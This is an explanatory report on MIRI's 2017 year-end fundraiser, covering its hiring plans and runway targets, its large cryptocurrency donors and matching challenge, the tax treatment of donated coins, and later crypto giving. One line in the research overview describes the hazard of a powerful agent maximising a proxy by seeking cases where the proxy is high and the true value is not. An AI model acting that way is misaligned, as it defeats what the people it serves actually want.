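# MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser and Its Cryptocurrency Donations

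## What did MIRI want the money for, and how did it set its targets?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting very capable AI systems to do what people actually want. In December 2017 it held a year-end fundraiser whose highest target was $1.25 million. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that it raised twice that, $2,504,625 from 358 donors, about two-thirds of it in cryptocurrency. This remained MIRI's record until its December 2025 fundraiser, which raised $3.4 million including matching funds, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

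By 2017, MIRI was old for its field but still small. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry as edited by Leo (2022). It expected to spend about $1.9 million in 2017, and that December it asked donors to support a plan to spend nearly twice as much by 2019.

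### The research and the people it needed

MIRI (2017) opened the campaign on 1 December with a post, *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser*, that made its case for funding. MIRI argued that for the long-run future to go well, humanity would need a stable period in which to work out what it wants. Before that, humanity would have to get through a dangerous period in which somebody might build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) and lose control of it. MIRI thought the most likely way through was for a careful project to build an AGI with only the few abilities needed to end the danger. The developers would have to understand how their system broke problems down and solved them. MIRI expected that making most AGI designs safe after the fact would take years, so it wanted to influence the choice of design early by improving the theory.

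MIRI's name for the theory is agent foundations. Standard models of decision-making put a sharp line between the agent and its surroundings, as if the agent were a player looking down at a board. An AI in the real world is part of the thing it reasons about and smaller than it, and it may have to reason about itself as well. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, divided the resulting problems into four groups:

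- Decision theory: what it means for an agent to consider an action it will not take, when the agent is itself a piece of the world whose behaviour is in question.
- World-models: how an agent can represent a world that contains the agent, and how it should reason when it cannot work out every consequence of what it knows.
- Subsystem alignment: how to keep a system from producing internal processes that pursue goals of their own.
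- Robust delegation: how to hand a task to another agent, such as an AI or a successor, and be able to trust it. One hazard here is that a powerful agent told to maximise a proxy for what people value will seek out the cases where the proxy is high and the real value isn't.

For years, MIRI had hired mathematicians to do its mathematical research, but its plans changed in 2017. That April, in *2017 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI told supporters that its senior staff now thought AGI was likely to arrive sooner than they had believed, citing AlphaGo's victories at Go and the money flowing into AI research, among other things. It planned to spend the year on new and "very preliminary" lines of research, to keep that work private at least until late 2017, and to hire software engineers who could build and test ideas quickly.

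Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave the fullest explanation of why MIRI wanted engineers a year after the campaign, in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). He wrote that the new work involved writing software to test the researchers' intuitions. MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by finding a rather unusual kind of mathematician, but good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new projects. The aim was still to clear up basic confusions about what alignment and intelligence are, not to produce better commercial AI.

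Donors in December 2017 had less than that to go on. MIRI told them it would make "a stronger push to experiment and explore some ideas in implementation", and warned in a footnote that most experiments fail. It described its published work on agent foundations at length but gave a few sentences to the new research, which was the main reason it wanted to grow. Donors to the expansion were mostly trusting MIRI's judgment about work they could not see.

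MIRI wanted to hire around ten new research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. It looked for engineers who could program well and were committed to its aims, and it was generally willing to pay good candidates whatever salary they needed. It had already hired two engineers: Jesse Liptrap, who had spent four years at Google, and Nick Tarleton, formerly lead architect at a search startup. In its next appeal, a year later, MIRI (2018) told donors that it had made only two of the ten hires.

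MIRI's point estimates for its budget, if the hiring succeeded, were $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. Dividing the whole increase from 2017 to 2019 among the ten new people gives about $160,000 each per year, including overheads, which looks reasonable for engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The figure is rough because some would have arrived partway through 2019 and other costs would also have risen.

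MIRI called these estimates highly uncertain, and its recent record supports the caution. In April it had planned to spend $2.1–2.5 million in 2017. By December it had cut the forecast to $1.9 million because turnover had left it with fewer net additions to staff than it had budgeted for. Four full-time researchers had joined by the summer and two had left, according to MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). MIRI's review of the year (2018) put actual spending at just below $2.1 million, nearly $200,000 more than the December forecast.

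The plan also dropped MIRI's earlier goal of growing slowly to a budget of $3–4 million, with 13 to 17 research staff, and then stopping. MIRI now thought extra money would produce useful work roughly in proportion to the number of researchers it could add, and it did not expect to run out of important things for them to do.

### The money MIRI already had

By the time the campaign opened, MIRI had raised around $3.16 million in 2017, a little over its $3 million goal for the year. One investor had given $1.01 million in May in Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker in San Francisco, had given $1.25 million. Everyone else had given about $900,000.

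The $1.25 million was the first payment of a three-year, $3.75 million grant that Open Philanthropy made in October. It had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about the research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gives two main reasons for making another grant sooner and for more money. First, a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy regarded as outstanding had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Second, Open Philanthropy had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It was still sceptical on balance, but had become more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely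 valuable.

The terms of the grant mattered more to the December campaign than the reasons for it. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget and usually avoided giving more, so that no grantee would depend too heavily on it. MIRI explained in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that the yearly $1.25 million was 50% of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend in 2018–2020, and that the increase in support depended on its ability to raise the other half elsewhere.

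That conservative estimate works out at $2.5 million a year, less than the budgets MIRI announced on 1 December. Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million a year would cover about 45% of the 2018 budget and 36% of the 2019 budget. Open Philanthropy had said it might give more if MIRI could use the money well and find more outside support, but MIRI did not plan on this. At the 2019 budget, other donors would have to supply about $2.25 million a year.

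### How MIRI arrived at three targets

MIRI set its targets by asking how much it needed to raise to keep a runway of a year and a half going into 2019. Runway is the time an organisation could keep operating on its reserves at its planned rate of spending. In earlier years MIRI had used one year, and it now thought 18 months more suitable for a larger organisation. (It has since gone further: MIRI (2025) gives its goal as at least two years of reserves.)

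MIRI published its assumptions without the arithmetic, but it is possible to rebuild the calculation and land close to the middle target.

MIRI forecast that, if hiring went to plan, its reserves plus the second Open Philanthropy payment would leave it with about 9 months of runway at the start of 2019. Its tax filings support this forecast. The Form 990 data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show net assets of $3.10 million at the end of 2016. Adding the $3.16 million raised by December 2017 and the $1.25 million due in 2018, then subtracting spending of $1.9 million for 2017 and $2.8 million for 2018, leaves about $2.8 million, enough for nine and a half months at $3.5 million a year.

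So MIRI was about 9 months short of the 18 it wanted. At the 2019 rate of $3.5 million a year, 9 months came to about $2.6 million, which it had to raise from donors other than Open Philanthropy between December 2017 and the start of 2019.

MIRI assumed that about a third of the $2.6 million it needed from donors would come in the current campaign. The third comes from treating the next thirteen months of donations as three equal parts: this campaign, the next one in late 2018, and everything donors gave in between. MIRI (2017) stated in the copy of the appeal it posted to the Effective Altruism Forum that the third excluded Open Philanthropy's money. A third of $2.6 million is about $875,000, and MIRI's middle target was $850,000. The difference is about eight days of runway, well within the rounding in "around 9 months".

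The same calculation explains the other two targets. The last column below shows the yearly budget that MIRI could sustain for 18 months with its 9 months of reserves (about $2.6 million) plus three times the target.

| Target | What MIRI expected it to allow | Three times the target | Yearly budget with 18 months of runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, $625,000 | The 2018 hiring plan, with growth probably slowing or stopping in 2019 | $1.88M | $3.0M |
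| Mainline growth, $850,000 | The full two-year plan, roughly doubling the research staff | $2.55M | $3.45M |
| Rapid growth, $1,250,000 | Hiring about twice as fast, or higher salaries for top candidates | $3.75M | $4.25M |

The basic target would have supported a budget only a little above the $2.8 million planned for 2018, which fits MIRI's warning that growth would then stall. The figure for rapid growth is somewhat too high, because faster hiring in 2018 would have used some of the reserves before 2019 began.

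The runway estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the December campaign normally supplies a third of MIRI's donations. If the usual share were half, reaching $850,000 would have implied only $1.7 million in total donations and a runway of about 15 months. If it were a quarter, the runway would have been nearly 21 months. MIRI considered a third roughly in line with previous years, and the 2016 figures give some support. That year's only official campaign raised $589,248 (MIRI 2016), about a third of what MIRI took in over the year apart from Open Philanthropy's grant. The comparison is loose, because 2016 had one campaign and the thirteen months from December 2017 would include two.

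The 2016 campaign fell about $160,000 short of its lowest target, which MIRI (2016) had set at $750,000. A year later MIRI wanted a longer runway and a much bigger budget, but its lowest target was $125,000 smaller because the new grant and the Ether gift had already provided much of the money it needed.

### Windfalls, and what MIRI would do with more

MIRI prudently left large surprise gifts out of the calculation because it thought it unwise to "bank on unpredictable windfalls". It set its targets by treating a campaign as a sample of ordinary giving and multiplying by three. The final total of $2.5 million was inflated by one-off gifts from people who had just made a fortune in cryptocurrency, so it did not imply that $7.5 million was on the way.

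MIRI said that if its funding grew tenfold, it would first try to hire even faster, by offering candidates well-paid trial periods and doing more outreach where it expected to find them. Once more money could no longer speed up hiring, it would probably start new initiatives that approached AI risk from other angles. It did not expect to spend the extra money on its existing programmes. Donations beyond $1.25 million would therefore fund something less definite than the ten hires.

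MIRI also acknowledged that its reserves were "much more solid than they have been in the past" relative to its size. It told long-time supporters that, with its longer runway, this might be a better year than usual to consider other projects. According to the reconstruction, MIRI had enough money to last until about September 2019, even if it hired at the planned pace and received no further gifts. Still, it knew of no other place where it thought an extra dollar would do more good, and it expected the result of the campaign to affect how fast it could grow over the next two years.

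## Who gave, and how much of it was cryptocurrency?

MIRI passed its lowest target, $625,000, within two weeks. By 14 December, 137 donors had given $697,638, and 76% of it was cryptocurrency, according to MIRI's *End-of-the-year matching challenge!* (2017). More than half of the total came from one person, Christian Calderon, who gave about $368,000 in bitcoin. MIRI calculated that the cryptocurrency share would have been 48% without his gift.

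Bitcoin was then near the top of a very steep climb. It had begun the year at about $1,000 and came close to $20,000 before the end of it, and some of its owners were giving part of their gains away. Roberts (2018), in *Bitcoin Charity Donations Soared 10-Fold Last Year, Fidelity Says*, reported that donors gave nearly $70 million in digital currencies during 2017 through Fidelity Charitable alone. (Fidelity Charitable is a US charity that takes in gifts and passes them on to causes the donors choose.)

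By 27 December MIRI had passed its highest target, $1.25 million. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor and co-founder of Ethereum, made the largest gift of the campaign toward the end of the month, giving Ether worth $763,970. MIRI counted gifts until midnight on 31 December and finished with $2,504,625 from 358 donors. About $1.8 million of that, or 72%, came in after the 14 December count.

### The gifts

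The table uses the amounts in MIRI's closing report. The last row is what remains after subtracting the others from the total.

| Donor | Amount | Form | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | $763,970 | Ether | 30.5% |
| Christian Calderon | $367,575 | Bitcoin | 14.7% |
| Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley (Matching Challenge) | about $300,000 | Bitcoin | 12.0% |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $100,000 | Apparently dollars | 4.0% |
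| Marius van Voorden | $59,251 | Bitcoin | 2.4% |
| 42 donors who gave $5,000–$50,000 | $631,595 | No breakdown | 25.2% |
| 75 donors who gave $500–$5,000 | $113,556 | No breakdown | 4.5% |
| Everything else | about $169,000 | No breakdown | 6.7% |

Buterin's gift was the third-largest single contribution MIRI had received. MIRI quoted no explanation from him when it announced the gift, and gave none when it thanked him again in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). MIRI wrote there that his earlier support totaled over $1 million, so the 2017 gift was most, but not all, of that support.

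MIRI called Calderon a "cryptocurrency enthusiast" and van Voorden an early bitcoin investor. Calderon seems to have given only once. His lifetime total in MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, last updated in April 2026, is $367,574, within a dollar of his December gift. Van Voorden's lifetime total is $71,461, about $12,000 more than he gave in December. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports work on threats to humanity's survival, gave MIRI $200,000 over the whole year.

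The 42 donors in the $5,000–$50,000 band gave about $15,000 each on average. Together they gave more than MIRI's entire 2016 campaign had raised ($589,248), and more than any single donor to the 2017 fundraiser except Buterin.

The last row covers roughly 235 people. If each of them gave less than $500, together they gave at most about $118,000, so at least $50,000 of the row's total must have come from somewhere else. Some of it likely came from employers' matching schemes, since MIRI mentioned that donors who used them contributed over $100,000 in December.

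MIRI put the cryptocurrency share of the whole campaign at 66%, or about $1.65 million. Buterin, Calderon, van Voorden and the three people behind the Matching Challenge gave about $1.49 million of that. These six donors accounted for 90% of the cryptocurrency donations and nearly 60% of everything MIRI raised that month. All the other cryptocurrency donors together gave about $160,000.

### The Matching Challenge

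On 9 December, Smith and the Crowleys announced that they would match gifts to ten charities dollar for dollar until the end of the month, up to $1 million in all. MIRI described all three as professional poker players. Smith was one, and a column in the poker magazine Card Player credited him with just under $20 million in tournament earnings. The column described the Crowleys, who are brothers, as successful players of daily fantasy sports, in which people pick teams of real athletes and win or lose money on how those athletes perform.

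They had done something similar a year earlier. Smith's 2016 drive raised $1.7 million, according to Card Player's *Poker Pro Dan Smith Raises $1.7M In Charity Drive*. Martin Crowley gave $525,000 to match other people's donations, and Tom Crowley added $500,000 once the drive passed $1 million.

Their partner in 2017 was Raising for Effective Giving, which the Effective Altruism Foundation ran to raise money from professional poker players, especially those who play for high stakes. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and its influence on the list of charities is easy to see:

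- Animal welfare: the Effective Altruism Funds' animal welfare fund and the Good Food Institute.
- Global health and development: the Against Malaria Foundation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, Helen Keller International's vitamin A programme and GiveDirectly.
- Criminal justice reform: bail funds in Brooklyn and Massachusetts, and Just City Memphis.
- Global catastrophic risk: MIRI, alone in its category.

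A donor could give through the challenge's website, or give to MIRI directly and email the receipt to the organisers. MIRI recommended giving directly, particularly to US taxpayers and anyone who wanted more payment options. If someone gave MIRI $1,000 either way before noon on 31 December, Smith and the Crowleys would give it another $1,000, until the matching funds ran out.

The organisers later doubled the pool to $2 million, which is why both figures appear in MIRI's posts. MIRI's share had a cap of $300,000, or 15% of the larger pool. Donors reached the cap within two weeks. Later gifts to MIRI still counted toward the fundraiser but were not matched.

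Donors to the ten charities had used up the $2 million in matching funds by 28 December, and Fedor Holz, another poker professional, then offered $250,000 more. The *EA Newsletter* (2018) gives the final total as $4.5 million, half of it matching funds and half from other donors. MIRI received about $600,000 of this, half from its donors and half from the match. This is consistent with the newsletter's statement that MIRI was one of five charities to receive more than $500,000 each. The newsletter also lists the Good Food Institute among the five, but MIRI gave the institute's total as $416,000, so one of the two sources may have left out some of the matching money.

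MIRI counted the match in its campaign total, so donors other than Smith and the Crowleys gave about $2.2 million of the $2.5 million.

### A blogger's smaller match

Jacob Falkovich, who writes the blog Putanumonit, made a much smaller offer on 10 December. In *Worried about AI* (2017), he promised to match his readers' gifts to any legitimate organisation working on existential risk, up to 0.3 bitcoin, then worth $5,150. His own money would go to MIRI. He was "reasonably certain" that MIRI was doing important work but less sure that it was the best organisation in the field, and he suggested five others for readers to consider.

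Falkovich argued that the world was spending absurdly little on the problem, and that research which takes 50 years can't usually be done in five with ten times the money. He also saw a tax reason to give that month, because a new US law was about to raise the standard deduction (the flat amount that people can subtract from their taxable income without listing their expenses) to $12,000 for an individual and $24,000 for a couple. Many donors would then get no tax benefit from the first several thousand dollars they gave each year, so he advised them to make their 2018 donations in 2017. If MIRI's supporters did this, some of the money it received in December would otherwise have arrived in 2018.

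His readers gave over $35,000, nearly seven times what he had offered to match. Three people account for almost all of it:

- James Landis gave one bitcoin, worth about $17,000 at the price Falkovich quoted. He said that giving bitcoin captured the whole gain in its price without the tax on that gain.
- Clark Gaebel gave $12,000. He had doubted that deep learning could lead to a general optimiser, and changed his mind when DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs.
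- Kevin Fischer gave $5,000. He had never donated to an AI alignment charity before and said that the post had convinced him to.

Most of these gifts went beyond the match, so matching money can't have been the main reason for them. MIRI thought the post had plausibly raised over $27,000 in a week, including Falkovich's own gift. That is about 1% of the campaign, but the post is one of the few places where people who gave ordinary amounts publicly explained why.

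### The total without cryptocurrency

MIRI would have reached its highest target, $1.25 million, without Buterin's gift. The campaign would have raised $1.74 million without it, and $1.37 million without Calderon's gift as well. Excluding the match too would bring the total to about $1.07 million, between the middle and highest targets.

Donations other than cryptocurrency made up 34% of the $2,504,625 total, or about $850,000. MIRI's middle target, which was meant to pay for its full two-year hiring plan, was also $850,000. Because MIRI rounded the cryptocurrency share to 66%, the actual amount from other donations could be anywhere from about $839,000 to $864,000, so we can't tell whether it was above or below the target.

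The closeness is a coincidence, but the comparison is useful because MIRI had deliberately left windfalls out of its targets, and the dollar gifts are the closest measure in the results of the ordinary giving it had planned around. On that reading, the campaign raised about as much as MIRI needed, and the cryptocurrency boom then roughly tripled the total.

The dollar gifts alone were about 45% more than the whole 2016 campaign raised. Without the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's $100,000, they were still more than 25% above the 2016 total.

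Without the boom, MIRI might have raised either more or less than $850,000. Some people who gave coins would probably have given a smaller amount in dollars. But the match came in bitcoin, and some of the dollar gifts may have come from people who wanted their money matched.

### The whole year, and where MIRI's figures disagree

In 2017 MIRI raised $5,849,500, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. About 43% of this came from the December campaign. By MIRI's count, 745 people and organisations contributed during the year, 38% more than in 2016, and giving grew among both small and large donors.

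The largest cryptocurrency gift of the year came almost seven months before Buterin's. On 30 May, an Ethereum investor sent MIRI $1.01 million in Ether without warning, according to MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017). It was MIRI's largest donation until Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million arrived in October. Together, this investor and Buterin supplied 30% of MIRI's income for the year.

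The investor has stayed anonymous, and MIRI has since described the donor only as a long-time supporter who invests in cryptocurrency. The share of MIRI's support that came from abroad rose from 20% in 2016 to 42% in 2017, and MIRI attributed most of the rise to this gift, which implies that the donor lived outside the United States. MIRI also said the share would have been 25% without the gift, but it seems to have mistakenly subtracted the $1.01 million only from its foreign support and not from the total. Subtracting it from both gives about 30%.

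Several of MIRI's other figures for 2017 are inconsistent, though most of the differences are trivial. Its closing report gives the number of donors to the campaign as 358, and its newsletter soon afterwards gives 341. Buterin's gift is $763,970 in the closing report and $764,970 in the review of the year. The match is $300,000 in one and $295,899 in the other.

There is a larger gap between the yearly total and the sum of its parts. MIRI raised around $3.16 million before the campaign and $2.50 million during it. Together these make about $5.66 million, which is about $185,000 less than the yearly total. MIRI had warned that the campaign total might rise slightly as it processed gifts that donors had started in December, and this may explain part of the difference.

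The most important discrepancy is in the cryptocurrency share of the year's donations, which MIRI put at about 42%. The May gift plus 66% of the December campaign comes to $2.66 million, or 45.5% of the yearly total, not counting any other cryptocurrency given between January and November. A 42% share would be about $200,000 less, which is too low to be consistent with these amounts.

MIRI may have added up only the biggest gifts. The four listed in its review (the Ether from May, Buterin's, Calderon's and the match) make up 41.7% of the year's total. A share of 42% would leave about $18,000 for all other cryptocurrency gifts in 2017, but van Voorden alone gave $59,251 in bitcoin. He gave it by mid-December, so a processing delay can't explain why it is missing. The true share was very probably 45% or more.

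The correction makes MIRI's ordinary growth look weaker. MIRI pointed out that even without cryptocurrency it had raised about $3.4 million, one and a half times its 2016 total, but $1.25 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, which had given $500,000 the year before. Without Open Philanthropy's money, the totals are roughly $1.8 million for 2016 and $2.1 million for 2017, a rise of about 20%. With the higher cryptocurrency share, the 2017 figure is $1.9 million and the rise is about 10%. Both comparisons are rough because the 2016 figure may also include some cryptocurrency, but either way most of the record 2017 total came from Open Philanthropy and a few people who held a great deal of bitcoin or Ether.

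## How were the cryptocurrency gifts handled, and did such giving last?

Someone whose coins have risen a lot in price can usually give more by donating the coins than by selling them and donating the cash. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) *Notice 2014-21* (2014), the guidance in force in December 2017, treats cryptocurrency as property, much like shares. People who sell coins for dollars therefore owe tax on the gain, while those who give the coins to a charity have no gain to report. The charity, being tax-exempt, normally pays no tax when it sells them.

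*A Gift of Cryptocurrency*, a guide for donors to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the example of a donor whose coins cost $1,000 three years ago and are now worth $10,000. At a capital gains rate of 23.8%, selling them would mean paying $2,142 in tax on the $9,000 gain, leaving $7,858 to give. If the donor gives the coins instead, the charity gets the full $10,000 and the donor can deduct $10,000 from taxable income. A donor who still wants to own coins can buy new ones with the cash they would have given, and any later gain will be measured from the new, higher purchase price.

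Taxgirl's *IRS Clarifies Tax Treatment for Virtual Currency Charitable Donations* (2020) explains that donors can deduct the full market value only of coins held for more than a year. For other coins, they can deduct the market value or what they paid, whichever is less. Someone who bought a bitcoin for $1,000 in January 2017 and gave it away that December, when it was worth $17,000, could deduct only $1,000. The biggest tax advantage therefore went to people who had bought before 2017.

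A donor who gives more than $5,000 in coins needs an appraisal and has to report the gift on IRS Form 8283. The deduction for long-held coins is limited to 30% of the donor's adjusted gross income, though the donor can carry the excess forward for up to five years. Someone with a fortune in bitcoin and an ordinary salary might never use the whole deduction on a very large gift, but would still avoid the tax on the gain. People who took the standard deduction also avoided that tax, although they couldn't deduct their gifts.

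Donors in December 2017 had to work most of this out from the general rules for property. The IRS didn't publish answers about donated cryptocurrency until late 2019, and it added those about the charity's duties on 26 December of that year, according to Proskauer's *IRS Issues New Guidance for Virtual Currency Donations*.

None of this helped donors who paid no US tax, and much of MIRI's support in 2017 came from abroad. Tax relief for donors abroad depended on their country. MIRI's *Tax-Advantaged Donations* explains that Dutch donors can claim relief directly because MIRI has charitable status there, while donors in Germany, Switzerland and Czechia can go through an intermediary if they give more than 20,000 euros or francs. Canadians had a similar route through the charity Rethink until it paused in July 2023.

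### Selling or holding

A charity that receives cryptocurrency has to decide when to sell it for dollars. Missouri Southern State University's planned-giving site, which reprints the IRS notice, advises charities to issue the receipt and sell on the next business day.

That would have been good advice in December 2017. Ether cost about $750 at the end of that month, rose to around $1,400 two weeks later, and ended 2018 at about $130. Bitcoin fell from about $14,000 to under $4,000 over the same year. Spreading the money across many coins wouldn't have helped much. A small cryptocurrency fund told its investors in January 2019 that an index of the 50 largest coins had fallen 71.5% while bitcoin fell 68% (HODL Fund, 2019).

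If MIRI had kept Buterin's gift of about $764,000 in Ether until the end of 2018, the gift would have been worth roughly $135,000. The difference would have paid for about four of the ten planned hires for a year. Ether Capital (2019), a company that held Ether through 2018, reported a loss of $2.05 per share, mainly because Ether's price fell. It then raised about $1.1 million from investors to restore its working capital, which a charity could not do in the same way because it has no shares to sell.

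By selling, MIRI risked missing a recovery in the price, which eventually came. In May 2021 Buterin gave MIRI another 1,050 Ether, worth $4,378,159, or about $4,170 each. At that price his 2017 gift would have been worth more than $4 million. But MIRI would have had to hold the Ether for over three years, through a fall of more than 80%, and it had raised the money to hire people over the next two years.

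Holding cryptocurrency also makes less sense for a charity with many cryptocurrency donors than for most investors. When prices fall, those donors have less to give, so the charity's coins lose value just as its income drops. And a donor who expects a coin to rise can keep it and give it later.

### What MIRI did with its coins

MIRI did not always sell donated cryptocurrency immediately. Its first large cryptocurrency gift came from Jed McCaleb, the creator of Ripple, who gave about $500,000 in XRP, the Ripple network's currency, around the start of 2014. In CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, said MIRI was converting some of the XRP to dollars and bitcoin, selling some to fans of the currency, and keeping "a significant chunk" as an investment. According to ProPublica's data, MIRI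 reported a net loss of $129,329 on assets it sold in 2014. These may have included XRP, but the data do not identify them.

In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI 3,001 MKR, tokens that carry voting rights in MakerDAO, a lending project on the Ethereum network. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. Its tax return for that year shows a net loss of $495,133 on assets sold. Even if the whole loss came from the MKR, it would be only about 3% of the gift, which would be consistent with a fairly quick sale of such a volatile token.

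MIRI has also kept one cryptocurrency holding for years. MIRI's *Independent Auditors’ Report for 2025* lists 979,542 lumens, the currency of the Stellar network, which McCaleb also developed, but does not name the donor. Until the end of 2024, MIRI recorded a donated coin at its value on the day of the gift and changed that figure only to write it down. The lumens therefore stayed on the books at $126,085 while their market value rose well above that, so the older accounts give little indication of what MIRI's coins were worth. In January 2025 MIRI adopted a new accounting rule that requires current market values, which added $201,261 to its net assets. It then recorded an unrealised loss of $131,059 on cryptocurrency over the rest of the year.

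The records are much less clear for the 2017 gifts. MIRI's filings for 2018 show a $788,889 gap between two revenue figures, which at first looks like a large loss on coins. MIRI reported revenue of $5,708,399 on its Form 990, the annual return that US charities make public, but $4,919,510 in its audited accounts. The return, as reproduced by Civic Intelligence, a website that publishes data from nonprofits' tax filings, attributes the whole gap to unrealised losses on investments, meaning a fall in the price of things MIRI still owned. The form leaves such losses out of revenue, while the audited accounts include them.

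Either holding about $950,000 of Ether through 2018 or an ordinary fall in the stock market would have produced a loss of that size. MIRI had $5.1 million in publicly traded securities at the end of 2018, so a drop of about 13% would have been enough, and US shares fell by roughly that much in the last three months of the year. The same kind of gap appeared in 2022, this time of $2.43 million. MIRI's *Independent Auditor’s Report for 2023* (2024) lists that loss under investments, separately from cryptocurrency. In 2019, when Ether's price barely changed overall, MIRI's net assets gained about $1 million in the same way.

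MIRI may have recorded its coins under another line in the 2018 return, "other securities", which fell from $314,985 to $109,235 during the year. It also reported 135 non-cash gifts of "miscellaneous securities" worth $189,003 in total, and so many small gifts were probably cryptocurrency. But even if everything in that line and all those gifts had been coins that became worthless, the loss would have been about $504,000. Coins could explain the whole $788,889 only if MIRI had classified many of them as something else. The returns don't settle the question, and any breakdown would be in the notes to the 2018 audit.

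The audited figures for 2022 imply that MIRI began that year with about $127,000 of cryptocurrency on its books, nearly all of which seems to have been the lumens. So by the end of 2021 it had sold nearly all of the 2017 coins, as well as Buterin's second gift.

MIRI's net gains on assets sold were tiny from 2017 to 2020: $19,165 in 2017, $13,367 in 2018, nothing in 2019 and $4,115 in 2020. Ether more than tripled in price between the $1.01 million gift of May 2017 and the end of that year, then lost most of its value. If MIRI had held a lot of Ether for months before selling it, those figures would probably show a big gain or loss.

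Quick sales are therefore the most likely explanation, but gains and losses may instead have cancelled out, or MIRI may have written coins down before selling them, which would leave little loss to record at the sale. MIRI's handling of the XRP and the lumens is also a reason not to infer a fixed policy of selling at once.

### Cryptocurrency giving after 2017

MIRI received far less cryptocurrency money in its next year-end campaign. *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* reports that 348 donors gave $951,817, about 6% of it from cryptocurrency holders. That is around $57,000, compared with $1.65 million a year earlier. MIRI attributed the drop to lower cryptocurrency prices.

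About half of the $57,000, a little over $31,000 in Ether, came through one event run by the company WeTrust. The event was the first trial of a matching formula that Buterin had developed with Glen Weyl and Zoë Hitzig, which gives heavy weight to the number of donors to a charity as well as the amount they give. MIRI received 64 qualifying donations, compared with 22 for the next charity, and over 91% of the matching money.

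Dollar giving held up much better, though how well depends on whether matching gifts are counted. Without cryptocurrency, the 2018 campaign raised about $895,000, slightly more than the $850,000 of 2017. But the 2017 figure excludes the match from Dan Smith and the Crowleys, which came in bitcoin. The 2018 figure includes an equivalent match of $229,000, most of which must have come in dollars. Without that match, the 2018 total is about $666,000, more than a fifth below the 2017 figure. Some of that fall may be due to the tax change that led Falkovich to advise people to make their 2018 donations early.

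According to *2018 in review* (2019), cryptocurrency made up 23% of the $5.1 million MIRI received in 2018, or about $1.2 million. One person, whom MIRI called "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", gave $1.02 million of this through Rethink's fund for Canadian donors. All other cryptocurrency donors together gave about $150,000.

The table shows the years with available figures. The figures from 2022 onward count only gifts that MIRI received as coins, so they exclude cryptocurrency that a donor or an intermediary had already sold.

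| Year | Cryptocurrency gifts | Where most of it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $2.5 million by MIRI's count, but probably nearer $2.7 million | An anonymous investor, Buterin, Calderon and the match |
| 2018 | About $1.2 million | An anonymous investor in Canada |
| 2021 | At least $19.97 million | An anonymous investor ($15.59 million) and Buterin ($4.38 million) |
| 2022 | $1,499 | Not stated |
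| 2023 | $9,582 | Not stated |
| 2024 | $9,998 | Not stated |
| 2025 | $118,510 | Not stated |

The two gifts of May 2021 arrived during another cryptocurrency boom and were worth about eight times as much as the entire 2017 fundraiser. They made up 77% of the contributions MIRI reported that year. Under the terms of the MKR gift, MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of it in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. These terms gave MIRI several years of steady funding, which the 2017 gifts had not done.

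MIRI has published conflicting accounts of who gave the MKR. In 2021, it announced that the donor was the investor who gave $1.01 million in Ether in 2017. But the list of largest donors in its *Transparency and Financials* has one anonymous Ethereum investor for "2018 and 2021" and "a different" one for 2017. A November 2024 version of the list made the same distinction.

The list is probably right. MIRI had already numbered the Canadian donor "#2" in its review of 2018, which implies it knew this was a new person. The gifts of $1.01 million and $1.02 million came a year apart and would be easy to mix up in an announcement. If the list is right, the investor who gave in May 2017 has not made another gift of comparable size under that description, and the "long-time supporter" in the 2021 announcement is somebody else.

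Buterin made only one more large gift to MIRI, in 2021. MIRI lists his lifetime total as $5,411,216. Subtracting the 2021 gift leaves about $1.03 million, which is in line with MIRI's figure for his earlier support, so he seems to have given little or nothing since 2021.

MIRI ran no fundraisers between 2019 and December 2025. The 2025 campaign raised $1.8 million from individual donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, against a goal of $6 million. In its report on the campaign, MIRI noted that cryptocurrency markets had been down for much of the last quarter. It had historically seen "substantial support from crypto-linked donors during boom years", and thought the downturn might have reduced such giving. Cryptocurrency gifts in all of 2025 came to less than 7% of what individuals gave in that campaign, about the same share as in 2018.

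High prices alone have not been enough to bring back large cryptocurrency donations, however. Bitcoin first passed $100,000 in December 2024, but MIRI received less than $10,000 in cryptocurrency that year. It wasn't running a fundraising campaign, and it had much less need of one after the gifts of 2021.

A large gift has also come just after a downturn. MIRI's donor list includes another anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave at least $500,000 in 2026. This may well be the person who offered MIRI $2.9 million that January to help it reach its fundraising goal. The list seems to run roughly from largest donor to smallest, and $2.9 million would fit the investor's place between Buterin, at $5.4 million, and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, at $1.6 million.

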